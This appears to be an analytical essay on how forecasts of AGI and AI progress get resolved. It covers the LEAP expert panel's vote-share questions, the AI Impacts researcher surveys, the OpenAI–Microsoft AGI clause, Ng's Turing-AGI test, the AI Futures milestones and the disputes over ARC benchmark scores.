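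The definition usefully fixes the standard at 2025 performance, so the bar doesn't rise as professionals get better with the help of AI. Requiring a commercial system excludes models that only a laboratory's staff have seen, and the cost limit rules out systems too expensive for anyone to use. But the word "every", read literally, means that a single occupation where the system falls short would prevent a yes resolution, just as one missing item does on a Metaculus checklist. There are hundreds of occupations and nobody on the panel is going to check them all, so each voter will have to decide how literally to take the word.

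A footnote in the post gives a second definition, in which the forecast is for the first year a commercial system outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the top human is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, but doing so on "the vast majority" of tasks may be easier than on 90% of them in every occupation. Two voters who remembered different definitions could therefore vote differently even if they agreed about what AI can do.

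### How a vote share became a probability

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, included a broader question about AI progress. Respondents read three scenarios for the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one, in December 2030, as the best match for reality. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the "moderate" one, it can do nearly all such jobs of up to five days. In the "rapid" one, no freelance software engineer can outperform it, and it can write a prize-worthy novel and compress years of research into months or less.

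The experts' average answer was 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". When FRI published the report in November 2025, it described the first figure as a "23% chance" of rapid progress. But the experts had predicted a share of the vote rather than a probability, and a candidate whom forecasters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

The survey asked how many panelists would choose "rapid". The report's main text instead described the answers as the chance that progress will be rapid, and a footnote as the chance that the panel will choose "rapid". Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer there, worked out its consequences.

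titotal's example is an expert who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. This expert expects the panel to pick "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid and with 20% probability if it isn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then

$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 36\%$$

This calculation uses the formula for P(yes) from the first section, with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2. Even if the panel has only a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, the answer is 28%, which is still above the expert's real belief.

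For the vote-share question, titotal imagines a panel of 57 people. If 90% of them choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 20% do so otherwise, that makes about 51 votes or 11. (titotal's post gives 49 and 13, but those don't produce its final answers, and 51 and 11 do.) The expert has to give one number, and the best number depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the square of the error, large misses are very costly and the best answer is the mean:

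$$0.23 \times 51 + 0.77 \times 11 \approx 20 \text{ votes}$$

That is 35% of the panel, a result the expert is sure won't occur. If the penalty is the size of the error rather than its square, the best answer is the median. Since there is a 77% chance of 11 votes, the median is 11, or about 20% of the panel.

| What the expert is asked for | Best answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 23% |
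| Chance that the panel picks "rapid" | 36% |
| Share of votes for "rapid", squared error | 35% |
| Share of votes for "rapid", absolute error | 20% |

LEAP scores such answers by squared error. Under titotal's assumptions about the panel, the published 23% implies that the experts' average probability of rapid progress would be only (0.23 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or 4%. With the panel that errs 10% of the time in either direction, it would be 16%. If the experts ignored the wording and gave their own probability, it would be 23%.

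Nobody knows how many respondents had each version of the question in mind. The scenario descriptions were several pages long, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading the question. If FRI's own researchers confused the three versions while writing the report, it is hard to believe that 1,400 members of the public kept them apart. titotal concludes that the result should always carry a caveat, which seems right.

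FRI corrected the report by early December 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, now states that the average expert predicts 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, objected to calling the error important, because the report had five main findings and each rested on several pieces of evidence. That is fair to the report as a whole, but anyone who wanted to know what experts thought about AGI-like progress by 2030 would have looked first at this number.

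### Whether "slow" had already happened

A vote in 2030 will settle the scenario question only if the voters understand the scenarios in roughly the same way, but readers in late 2025 did not. Bouchard thought even the "slow" scenario was wildly optimistic and put its chance of coming true by the end of 2030 well below one in a thousand. One of the report's authors replied that other people thought the scenario had already come true.

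The "slow" scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, with occasional human help. Bouchard noted that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. But the scenario also includes AI that drafts emails, plans holidays and reviews research literature, and a reader who gave more weight to those abilities could easily decide that 2025 was close enough to the scenario.

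There was no option for less progress than "slow". FRI answered that voters only have to choose the best match, so "slow" also covers anything below it. That makes the question answerable, but a vote for "slow" could come from someone who thinks AI can do everything in the description or from someone who thinks it can do hardly any of it.

A panel has less room to disagree when the question is narrower. LEAP also asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, must first report a solution. Five mathematicians from the relevant field then vote on whether the AI's contribution was original and important and probably couldn't have been produced without AI. The median expert gave a 20% chance of such a result by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The mathematicians may still disagree about how much the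 AI contributed, but they only have to judge one proof.

### Scoring people on what others will say

FRI could have avoided the confusion by asking experts for their own probability of rapid progress. It didn't because it wanted to score the answers. Scores show which forecasters deserve attention, and prizes for accuracy give people a reason to answer carefully and honestly. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who believes an event has probability *p* but reports *r* expects a penalty of

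$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2$$

which is smallest when *r* = *p*. Honesty is the best policy, but only if an outcome eventually arrives to compare the forecast with. Nobody can look up whether progress was "rapid", whereas anyone can count votes. Murphy and colleagues label this method of resolution "ground truth". That is accurate for the number of votes, but the votes are still opinions about AI.

When even a vote would come too late, people can be scored now on how their answers relate to everyone else's, which FRI calls an intersubjective metric. One version is the silver-standard method of Karger and colleagues, in which forecasters predict another team's median. Murphy and colleagues also mention choice matching, in which each respondent picks an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Their score depends partly on the accuracy of their own prediction and partly on that of predictions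 by people who picked the same answer. Someone who believes that progress was rapid will usually expect like-minded people to predict the answers best, so pretending to hold another view would tie their score to a group they expect to do worse.

Such methods can reward honesty, but they can't detect a mistake that the whole panel shares. If every panelist wrongly believes that progress has been slow, and knows that the others believe it too, they can all predict each other's answers perfectly and receive the highest score.

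Karger gives another reason for asking about the panel. If Bob will say "rapid" whatever happens, his own opinion is useless, but he may still be able to predict what his colleagues will say, and researchers can reward him for predicting well. titotal replies that one answer can't separate Bob's opinion of AI from his opinion of the panel.

titotal's remedy is to ask people for their own probability of each scenario and then, separately, how they expect the panel to vote. The first answer can't be scored, but it is the one most readers want, and the second keeps the forecasters accountable. FRI already asks some questions that it never intends to score. One is about AI's impact by 2040 on a scale from the technology of the month to an event that alters the fate of the planet, which FRI calls inherently subjective.

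The 2026 question about AGI is better than the scenario question in one respect. Forecasters estimate the probability that a majority will agree, so a vote share can't be mistaken for a probability. They still have to predict both what happens with AI and how the panel will judge it.

### Who will be on the panel

FRI plans to run LEAP's monthly surveys through 2028, but the vote on the three scenarios is due in December 2030, and the vote on AGI could come at any time this century. The experts who answered the first survey were 37 years old on average, so most of them will be around 60 or older by 2050, their median date for the AGI vote, and most will have retired by 2065. A forecast of how "LEAP panelists" will vote that far ahead is mostly a forecast about people nobody has chosen yet.

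The panel is already changing. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. By spring 2026, 264 of the original experts and superforecasters, who numbered fewer than 400, had completed both the first and eighth waves. Those who agreed to join also weren't a random sample of the people invited. About 28% of those who joined had ties to effective altruism, a movement that pays a lot of attention to risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of those who joined and 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues report that correcting for such differences did not meaningfully change the main results.

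If the panel changes a great deal or no longer exists in 2030, FRI will recruit another with a similar mix of professions. But the descriptions of that mix differ between the first two waves. Computer scientists make up 40% and economists 10% in the first wave, compared with 30% and 20% in the second. Industry stays at 15% and policy at 35%. Suppose that 60% of computer scientists and industry staff would vote that AGI exists, along with 45% of policy experts and 30% of economists. The yes vote would then be 52% with the first mix and 49% with the second, which would change the panel's answer from yes to no.

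So far this is a small risk, because the professions hardly differ in their forecasts. Only 8% of the comparisons between them showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. But experts who agree in 2025 about the future may still disagree in 2030 about what has already happened. An economist who sees little change in output and a programmer who has stopped writing code might give quite different answers.

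The same people can also change their standards. In the nine months to spring 2026, the share of returning experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely rating for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%. Forecasts should change when there is news, but a vote in 2030 will reflect both news about AI and changes in what the voters find impressive, and the count alone can't separate the two. To check, panelists could rate the models of 2025 again in 2030 against the same descriptions. If their ratings of the old models had changed, at least some of the shift in votes would be due to changes in the judges.

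In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated many of the risks assuming that a particular scenario comes true. Someone will have to decide which scenario came true before those estimates can be scored.

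## Human work as the yardstick: researcher surveys and the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

LEAP's definition of AGI compares AI with professionals at their own jobs. Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, suggested a similar yardstick in 2005. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his proposal to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass if they could "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably.

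People who ask about human-level AI often want to know what will happen to work, so an employment test addresses their question more directly than a conversation does. An AI system can win an imitation game by adopting a persona with good slang, without being able to wire a house or run a payroll. Measuring the fraction of human work that AI can do also shows partial progress, which a pass-or-fail result hides.

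The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's guide *What is AGI?* (2013) lists two rivals to Nilsson's employment test, both involving robots. In one, a robot walks into an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. In the other, it enrols at a university, takes the same classes as everyone else and gets a degree. The guide ranks Nilsson's test as the most demanding. The university test has a ready-made resolver, because examiners already decide who gets a degree. Employers' decisions are a less reliable way to resolve the employment test, because employers also consider the law, their customers and what they have already paid for, and so may keep a person whom a machine could replace.

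Nilsson's fraction also needs a list of jobs and a way to weight them. Suppose AI can do every desk job and no manual one, and that desk jobs make up 45% of jobs but 60% of wages. AI can then do most work by value but less than half by headcount. The list needs a date too. Most people in 1800 worked on the land, and machines now do most of that work, so they would score well on a list from that year. On a list updated every year, they might never get past halfway, because people keep moving into the jobs that machines can't do.

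### Every task or every occupation

The best-known surveys of AI researchers use the same yardstick but cover all human work instead of a fraction of it. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the 2024 results as "coming soon", but they don't seem to have appeared, so the October 2023 survey is the latest published edition.

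For the edition reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected email addresses for 20,066 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 to participants and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views about AI risk. They received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. The respondents know AI research well, but only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than humans.

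Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to different questions about human-level AI. One group, of 1,714 people, answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and another, of 774, about full automation of labour:

- **HLMI** exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- **Full automation of labour** exists when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any of them better and more cheaply than people.

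Both groups were asked to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption". The table shows the year in which each edition's combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

| Edition | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

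In 2023 the forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037.

The dates are in the wrong order, with full automation later than HLMI. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. If anything, the wording makes full automation slightly easier to reach, since it covers only what people do for a living and requires only that the machines could be built, not that they exist. Respondents were split at random, so a difference between the two groups can't explain the gap either.

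### Explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They mention that respondents may not see tasks and occupations as closely connected, and they point to two differences in how the survey presented the questions.

One possible explanation is that the full-automation group answered other questions first. They gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it. Full automation can't happen before the last job is automatable, so these respondents had just worked out a minimum for their own answer. The HLMI group had no such prompt, and many of them may have pictured a very capable machine without looking for the hardest task it would have to do. This explanation seems the most plausible, and it would be easy to test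 by asking some of the HLMI group to name the hardest task first.

The other difference is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption, such as a war. That can hardly account for the 69-year gap. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates for full automation gives about a 15% chance by 2047, when HLMI reaches 50%. Disruption alone would lower 50% to 15% only if respondents thought there was a 70% chance that a disruption would stop AI progress by then.

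The question format also made a large difference. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. For HLMI, the first group reached 50% after 34 years (about 2057) and the second after 17 years (about 2040). This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 editions.

Some of the gap may come from the arithmetic. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and reported the year when the average reached one half:

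$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t) = 0.5$$

The date when the average reaches 50% isn't the same as the median respondent's date. If one person in five says that full automation will never happen, the average reaches 50% only when the average among the other four fifths reaches 62.5%. Respondents asked about fixed years gave probabilities for full automation 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their curves are extrapolated beyond 2073. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting and averaging the curves involve judgement calls.

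In a third method, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Projecting that pace forward gives a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. But this estimate is for a typical area, and AI won't reach human level in every area until it does so in the slowest one.

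It would be wrong to treat either date as the researchers' settled view of when machines will match people at work.

Neither definition includes a way to decide whether it has been met, and the instruction to think about feasibility makes one harder to find. A hospital might keep its surgeons for legal reasons long after machines could replace them, so employment statistics couldn't settle the question. Somebody would have to judge, occupation by occupation, what machines could do if people built them. Even careful readers such as Sarma and colleagues have misread the instruction. They describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, contrary to what respondents were told.

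The label HLMI also varies in meaning. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in a forecasting exercise about 2025 gave a median of 2030 for HLMI. There the term meant AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, excluding physical work and regardless of cost. The participants were also different people answering at a later date, so the 17-year gap between 2030 and 2047 can't be attributed to any one cause.

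### OpenAI's AGI clause

A survey can do without a resolver because nothing depends on the answer, but the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft had a clause that would take effect if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' public statements. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing. Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

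OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Nilsson's fraction, this definition lacks the list of work and the weighting needed to measure "most". OpenAI's own board had the power to determine when the company had reached AGI. The board belonged to a nonprofit and was supposed to put its mission ahead of profit, but it still represented one party to the contract and would decide when the other party, Microsoft, lost its rights.

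In December 2024 The Information reported a more concrete definition from documents that OpenAI had given its investors. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

This made sense as a commercial term, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI had technology that could pay the investors in full. But it is a poor definition of human-level AI. A company might make $100 billion from a popular chatbot that falls well short of human ability, while a true AGI might earn little if several rivals had one too. The definition is also less objective than a check of past earnings, because the reported condition was that OpenAI's systems had the ability to earn $100 billion, and judging that requires a forecast.

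In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In the formula for P(yes), the panel could lower *f* by rejecting a premature claim. It could not improve *s* if OpenAI stayed silent, because the announced process began with OpenAI's declaration.

The panel did not last long. On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms, under which OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean the clause no longer applied, and The Verge reached the same conclusion.

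### What each side stood to lose

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI. Until then, its Azure cloud service also had exclusive rights to OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to want the panel to verify AGI early, since it could then sell API access through other clouds and keep its research methods to itself, while Microsoft had a reason to want verification delayed.

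For the research rights, winning a dispute about AGI would have been worth less each year. Confirmation of AGI in mid-2027 would have ended them three and a half years early, but confirmation in mid-2030 would have ended them only six months early. The announcement gave no such end date for the exclusive rights, so a dispute about them could have been expensive at any time.

The April 2026 terms use dates and a sum of money where the old ones used AGI, so checking whether they have been met doesn't require an expert panel. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue, and OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to a total cap.

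The companies never published the contractual definition of AGI, and the $100 billion figure is known only from press reports. The October announcement didn't name the panel's members or explain who would choose them, what evidence they would see, how they would vote, or what would happen if one side rejected the verdict. Without knowing those terms, an outsider could hardly have forecast when the clause would take effect, even with perfect knowledge of OpenAI's models.

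Opinions about AGI from outside OpenAI would not have started the process. In March 2026, while the clause was still in force, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a podcaster that AGI had been achieved. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, contrasted this with recent papers in which researchers said it hadn't been. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the company had reached AGI. By then the remark no longer put any of Microsoft's rights in question, but five months to a year earlier, lawyers might have had to work out whether his personal belief counted as a declaration.

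### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposed the Turing-AGI Test, which tests AI directly at work, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). The test subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and software such as Zoom. A judge designs a work assignment lasting several days. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

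Ng objects that the original Turing test rewards the ability to fool people, as when Loebner Prize programs imitated typing errors. He also criticizes benchmarks because developers know the test set in advance and end up tuning their models to it, at least indirectly. In his test, the judge can choose any task and keeps it secret until the test begins. He hopes that a public failure on the test would reduce some of the hype about AGI, which he thinks misleads students choosing a subject and executives choosing investments.

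Much of the test could be reproduced. Different laboratories could use the same computer, software, training material and time limit, and record everything the subject did. For call-centre work, they could use the same scripted callers and count how many problems the subject solved. But the choice of task can't be both secret and repeatable. Once a judge publishes an assignment so that others can check the result, developers can prepare for it, and it becomes another benchmark. One compromise would be to write a large pool of assignments, draw a few at random for each test and retire them afterwards. Each test would then use different tasks of roughly the same difficulty, as school exams do from year to year.

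A single assignment is also weak evidence of generality. If the judge picks a remote job at random, an AI that can do 60% of such jobs as well as a skilled human has a 60% chance of passing. If it has to pass five such assignments, its chance falls to 8%, while an AI that can do 95% of the jobs still has a 77% chance. Five assignments of several days each would take weeks, but that seems reasonable for a verdict on AGI.

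The phrase "as well as a skilled human" also needs a more precise definition, because skilled people differ and one person's performance varies from week to week. An AI exactly as good as the professionals would score below a single professional about half the time, much like the indistinguishable computer in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. Comparing it with the average of ten professionals, and allowing a small margin, would make the result steadier. The competition proposed in Ng's letter has no named organiser, and the letter doesn't specify the number of judges, tasks or professionals, or who would grade work that has no obvious score, such as a marketing plan.

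### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses work at an AI company as its yardstick. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher can automate all of the project's research and development. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task.

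By 2026 the group was describing the first two milestones in terms of what a company would prefer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the Superhuman AI Researcher at roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

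A preference has the advantage of covering the whole job, including the parts that no benchmark measures. But it seems to be a lower bar than replacing the staff. Suppose a company's engineers could produce 100 units of software a month without AI, its AI could produce 110 without engineers, and the two together produce 300. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, which meets the August definition. But it would still have good reason to keep the engineers, because firing them would cut its output by almost two thirds.

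No company faces this choice in practice, so nobody can observe the answer. The company's own managers are best placed to give one because they have seen the internal models, but they also have investors, regulators and employees to think about. Nobody appears to be responsible for deciding whether the milestones have been met. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025, and they may well grade these too, with outsiders arguing over the grades.

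The milestone for top experts is loose in a different way. In November, Lifland and colleagues described it both as AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks and as AI that can automate all white-collar work. An AI that only matched ordinary office workers at everything might meet the second description but not the first. The 2025 model's definition of superintelligence also requires a scale of ability, because the AI's lead over the best humans has to be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. If the median professional scores 50 on a test and the best human scores 80, a superintelligence would have to score 140, which is impossible if the test stops at 100.

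In November 2026 all the forecasters in the group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development, and they gave a 35–65% chance of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them, Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

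The forecast dates are so close that the lack of a resolver could matter within a year or so. The group's forecasting model originally tied the Automated Coder to the length of coding task that AI can complete, which outsiders can measure. But in August Lifland and colleagues conceded that it is unclear what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be.

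## Fixed test scores: the ARC question and a battery of cognitive tests

In principle, someone can settle a question about a benchmark score by running the test and counting the right answers, without guessing what a company would prefer or how a panel would vote. But when an AI scored above 85% on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles, two forecasting sites resolved questions about that threshold in opposite ways.

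François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced the ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the input into the output in every pair. In one puzzle, the rule extends a diagonal line until it touches a red obstacle and rebounds. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input, choosing the size of the grid and getting every cell right. The original test allows three attempts. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a test-taker can't learn one and reuse it.

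Chollet wanted a test that developers couldn't beat by preparing a system for it. A person has to learn to play chess well, so the skill is a sign of a general ability to learn, but a machine's developers can program the skill in or produce it with enough training data. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. ARC uses no language and assumes only very basic knowledge about objects, counting, geometry and goals. Chollet also rejected the Turing test because it leaves the definition of intelligence to unreliable human judges.

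He admitted that his hopes for ARC were speculative. His main evidence that it measures general ability was that people who do well on similar IQ-test puzzles tend to do well at other mental work. But his own argument about chess applies here, since a machine may get a high score in a different way from a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC could end up measuring an aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

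### The score announced on 20 December 2024

Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) opened in July 2024 and drew only four forecasters. Their median date was July 2026, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from June 2025 to March 2028. Metaculus settled the question on 22 December 2024 and gave 20 December as the answer, six months before that range began.

On 20 December OpenAI had announced its o3 model. Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, runs the benchmark and had tested the model on 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which it doesn't publish, and 400 public ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two levels of computing power, which OpenAI chose. With six samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set and 82.8% on the public one. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% and 91.5%.

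The larger run used about 172 times as much computing as the smaller one. At the prices ARC Prize adopted a year later, the larger run cost $4,560 per semi-private puzzle and the smaller one about $26. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

Only the larger run passed 85%, but it cost far more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's public leaderboard allowed for the whole test, so the official entry was 75.7%. The grand prize remained unclaimed. Its rules were stricter, requiring an efficient, open-source system to score 85% in a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions.

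Manifold's question, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, specified the public puzzles and a limit of roughly $10,000. It resolved "no" for the start of 2025. Metaculus resolved its own question the other way, and both resolutions were reasonable given how each question was worded.

| What counts | Best score by the end of 2024 | 85% reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Either of o3's test sets, at any cost | 91.5% | Yes |
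| Semi-private set, under $10,000 | 75.7% | No |
| Public set, roughly $10,000 | 82.8% | No |
| Private set, Kaggle contest entries combined | 81% | No |

A third question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), had almost the same wording as the first. It opened in October 2024, and its 12 forecasters gave a median date of August 2025.

### Who runs the test, on which items and with what resources

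"85% on ARC" doesn't specify the resources a system may use, and even a spending limit would need to specify which prices apply. Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a cost of $6,677 for the smaller run on the public puzzles. ARC Prize's page now lists $66,772 for that run, ten times as much. The higher figure is probably left over from March 2025, when the foundation temporarily used the prices of a more expensive model. At those prices, the 75.7% run would have cost about $20,000 and lost its place on the leaderboard. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) also finds more than thousandfold differences in cost between systems with similar accuracy.

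The choice of items matters because public puzzles may appear in a model's training data, and a score on a small sealed set depends more on which puzzles happen to be in it. If the 100 semi-private puzzles are a random sample of all the puzzles ARC Prize might have written, the 95% confidence interval for o3's score of 87.5% runs from about 80% to 93%. o3 could easily have scored below the threshold on a second set of 100.

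Who runs the test also matters, because outsiders can't repeat this result. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested. But ARC Prize published the prompt and o3's attempts, so anyone can check the scoring of the public puzzles. OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of ARC's public training set, which Chollet's rules allow, but nobody outside the company knows how much this helped.

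A better question would be when ARC Prize will report a score of at least 85% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 (the original benchmark's current name), achieved for less than $10,000 at the developer's published prices on the day of the report. This wording is clumsy, but it would have prevented most of these disputes.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

In March 2025, ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24% on the private set, at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% a year later. Yi-Chia Chen's system came first with 91.25%, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls this the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. An efficient system therefore passed 85% on sealed puzzles almost two years after Metaculus's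 date, although the puzzles were harder by then.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that another entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four L4 graphics processors, a twelve-hour limit and no internet access. The Metaculus question lacked this sort of detail.

The rules of the grand prize also changed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains that 2026 is the last year for this version on Kaggle, so the prize would go to the top score. A forecast that somebody would win the prize could therefore have come true without anyone reaching 85%. Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* avoided this problem by setting the threshold at 85% on the private set, whatever happened to the prize. But 85% is much harder to reach on ARC-AGI-2 than on the original, so a question needs to fix the version as well as the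 percentage.

ARC-AGI-3, announced in March 2026, replaces the static grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Scores depend on whether the AI finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

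In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat that baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even once AI could finish the games. But Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model keep only the notes it chooses. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

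| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

A question about "85% on ARC-AGI-3" would resolve "no" on the first column of scores and "yes" on the second, much as in 2024. OpenAI had raised the issue in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how similar settings affected GPT-5.6.

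The standard harness makes comparisons between companies fairer, while the adapter is closer to how customers can use the model. ARC Prize now reports scores from both, but it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

The spending limit has also become unclear. A note on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* restricts it to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, but each of GPT-6 Astra's runs on the semi-private games cost more than $17,000.

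### When nobody can write a harder test

ARC Prize doesn't treat a high score on any version of its test as proof of AGI. In his report on o3, Chollet proposed instead that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. He didn't think o3 qualified, partly because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

One qualifying task is enough to show that the criterion hasn't been met, and anyone with the task, some volunteers and access to the model can check. Deciding that it has been met requires someone to judge that the search for such tasks has gone on for long enough, because no experiment can show that none are left. If 1% of the tasks that designers think up would still qualify, a team that tries 100 has a 37% chance of finding none, and a team that tries 300 has a 5% chance.

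"Easy for regular humans" also has to be defined with a number. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, cites a study in which online workers averaged 64% on the original public evaluation set. Two people who tested the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation accepted a puzzle if at least two of the about nine or ten people who tried it solved it within two attempts. This shows that humans can solve each puzzle, but a puzzle that only two people in ten can solve isn't easy for a regular human.

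A forecasting platform could turn the criterion into a question by specifying how the search for tasks is run. It might offer a large prize for 100 tasks that at least 80% of randomly chosen adults solve within ten minutes and that the best public model mostly fails. If nobody won the prize within a year, the question would resolve "yes". The result would still depend on who entered and how hard they tried, but the judges would have little to decide.

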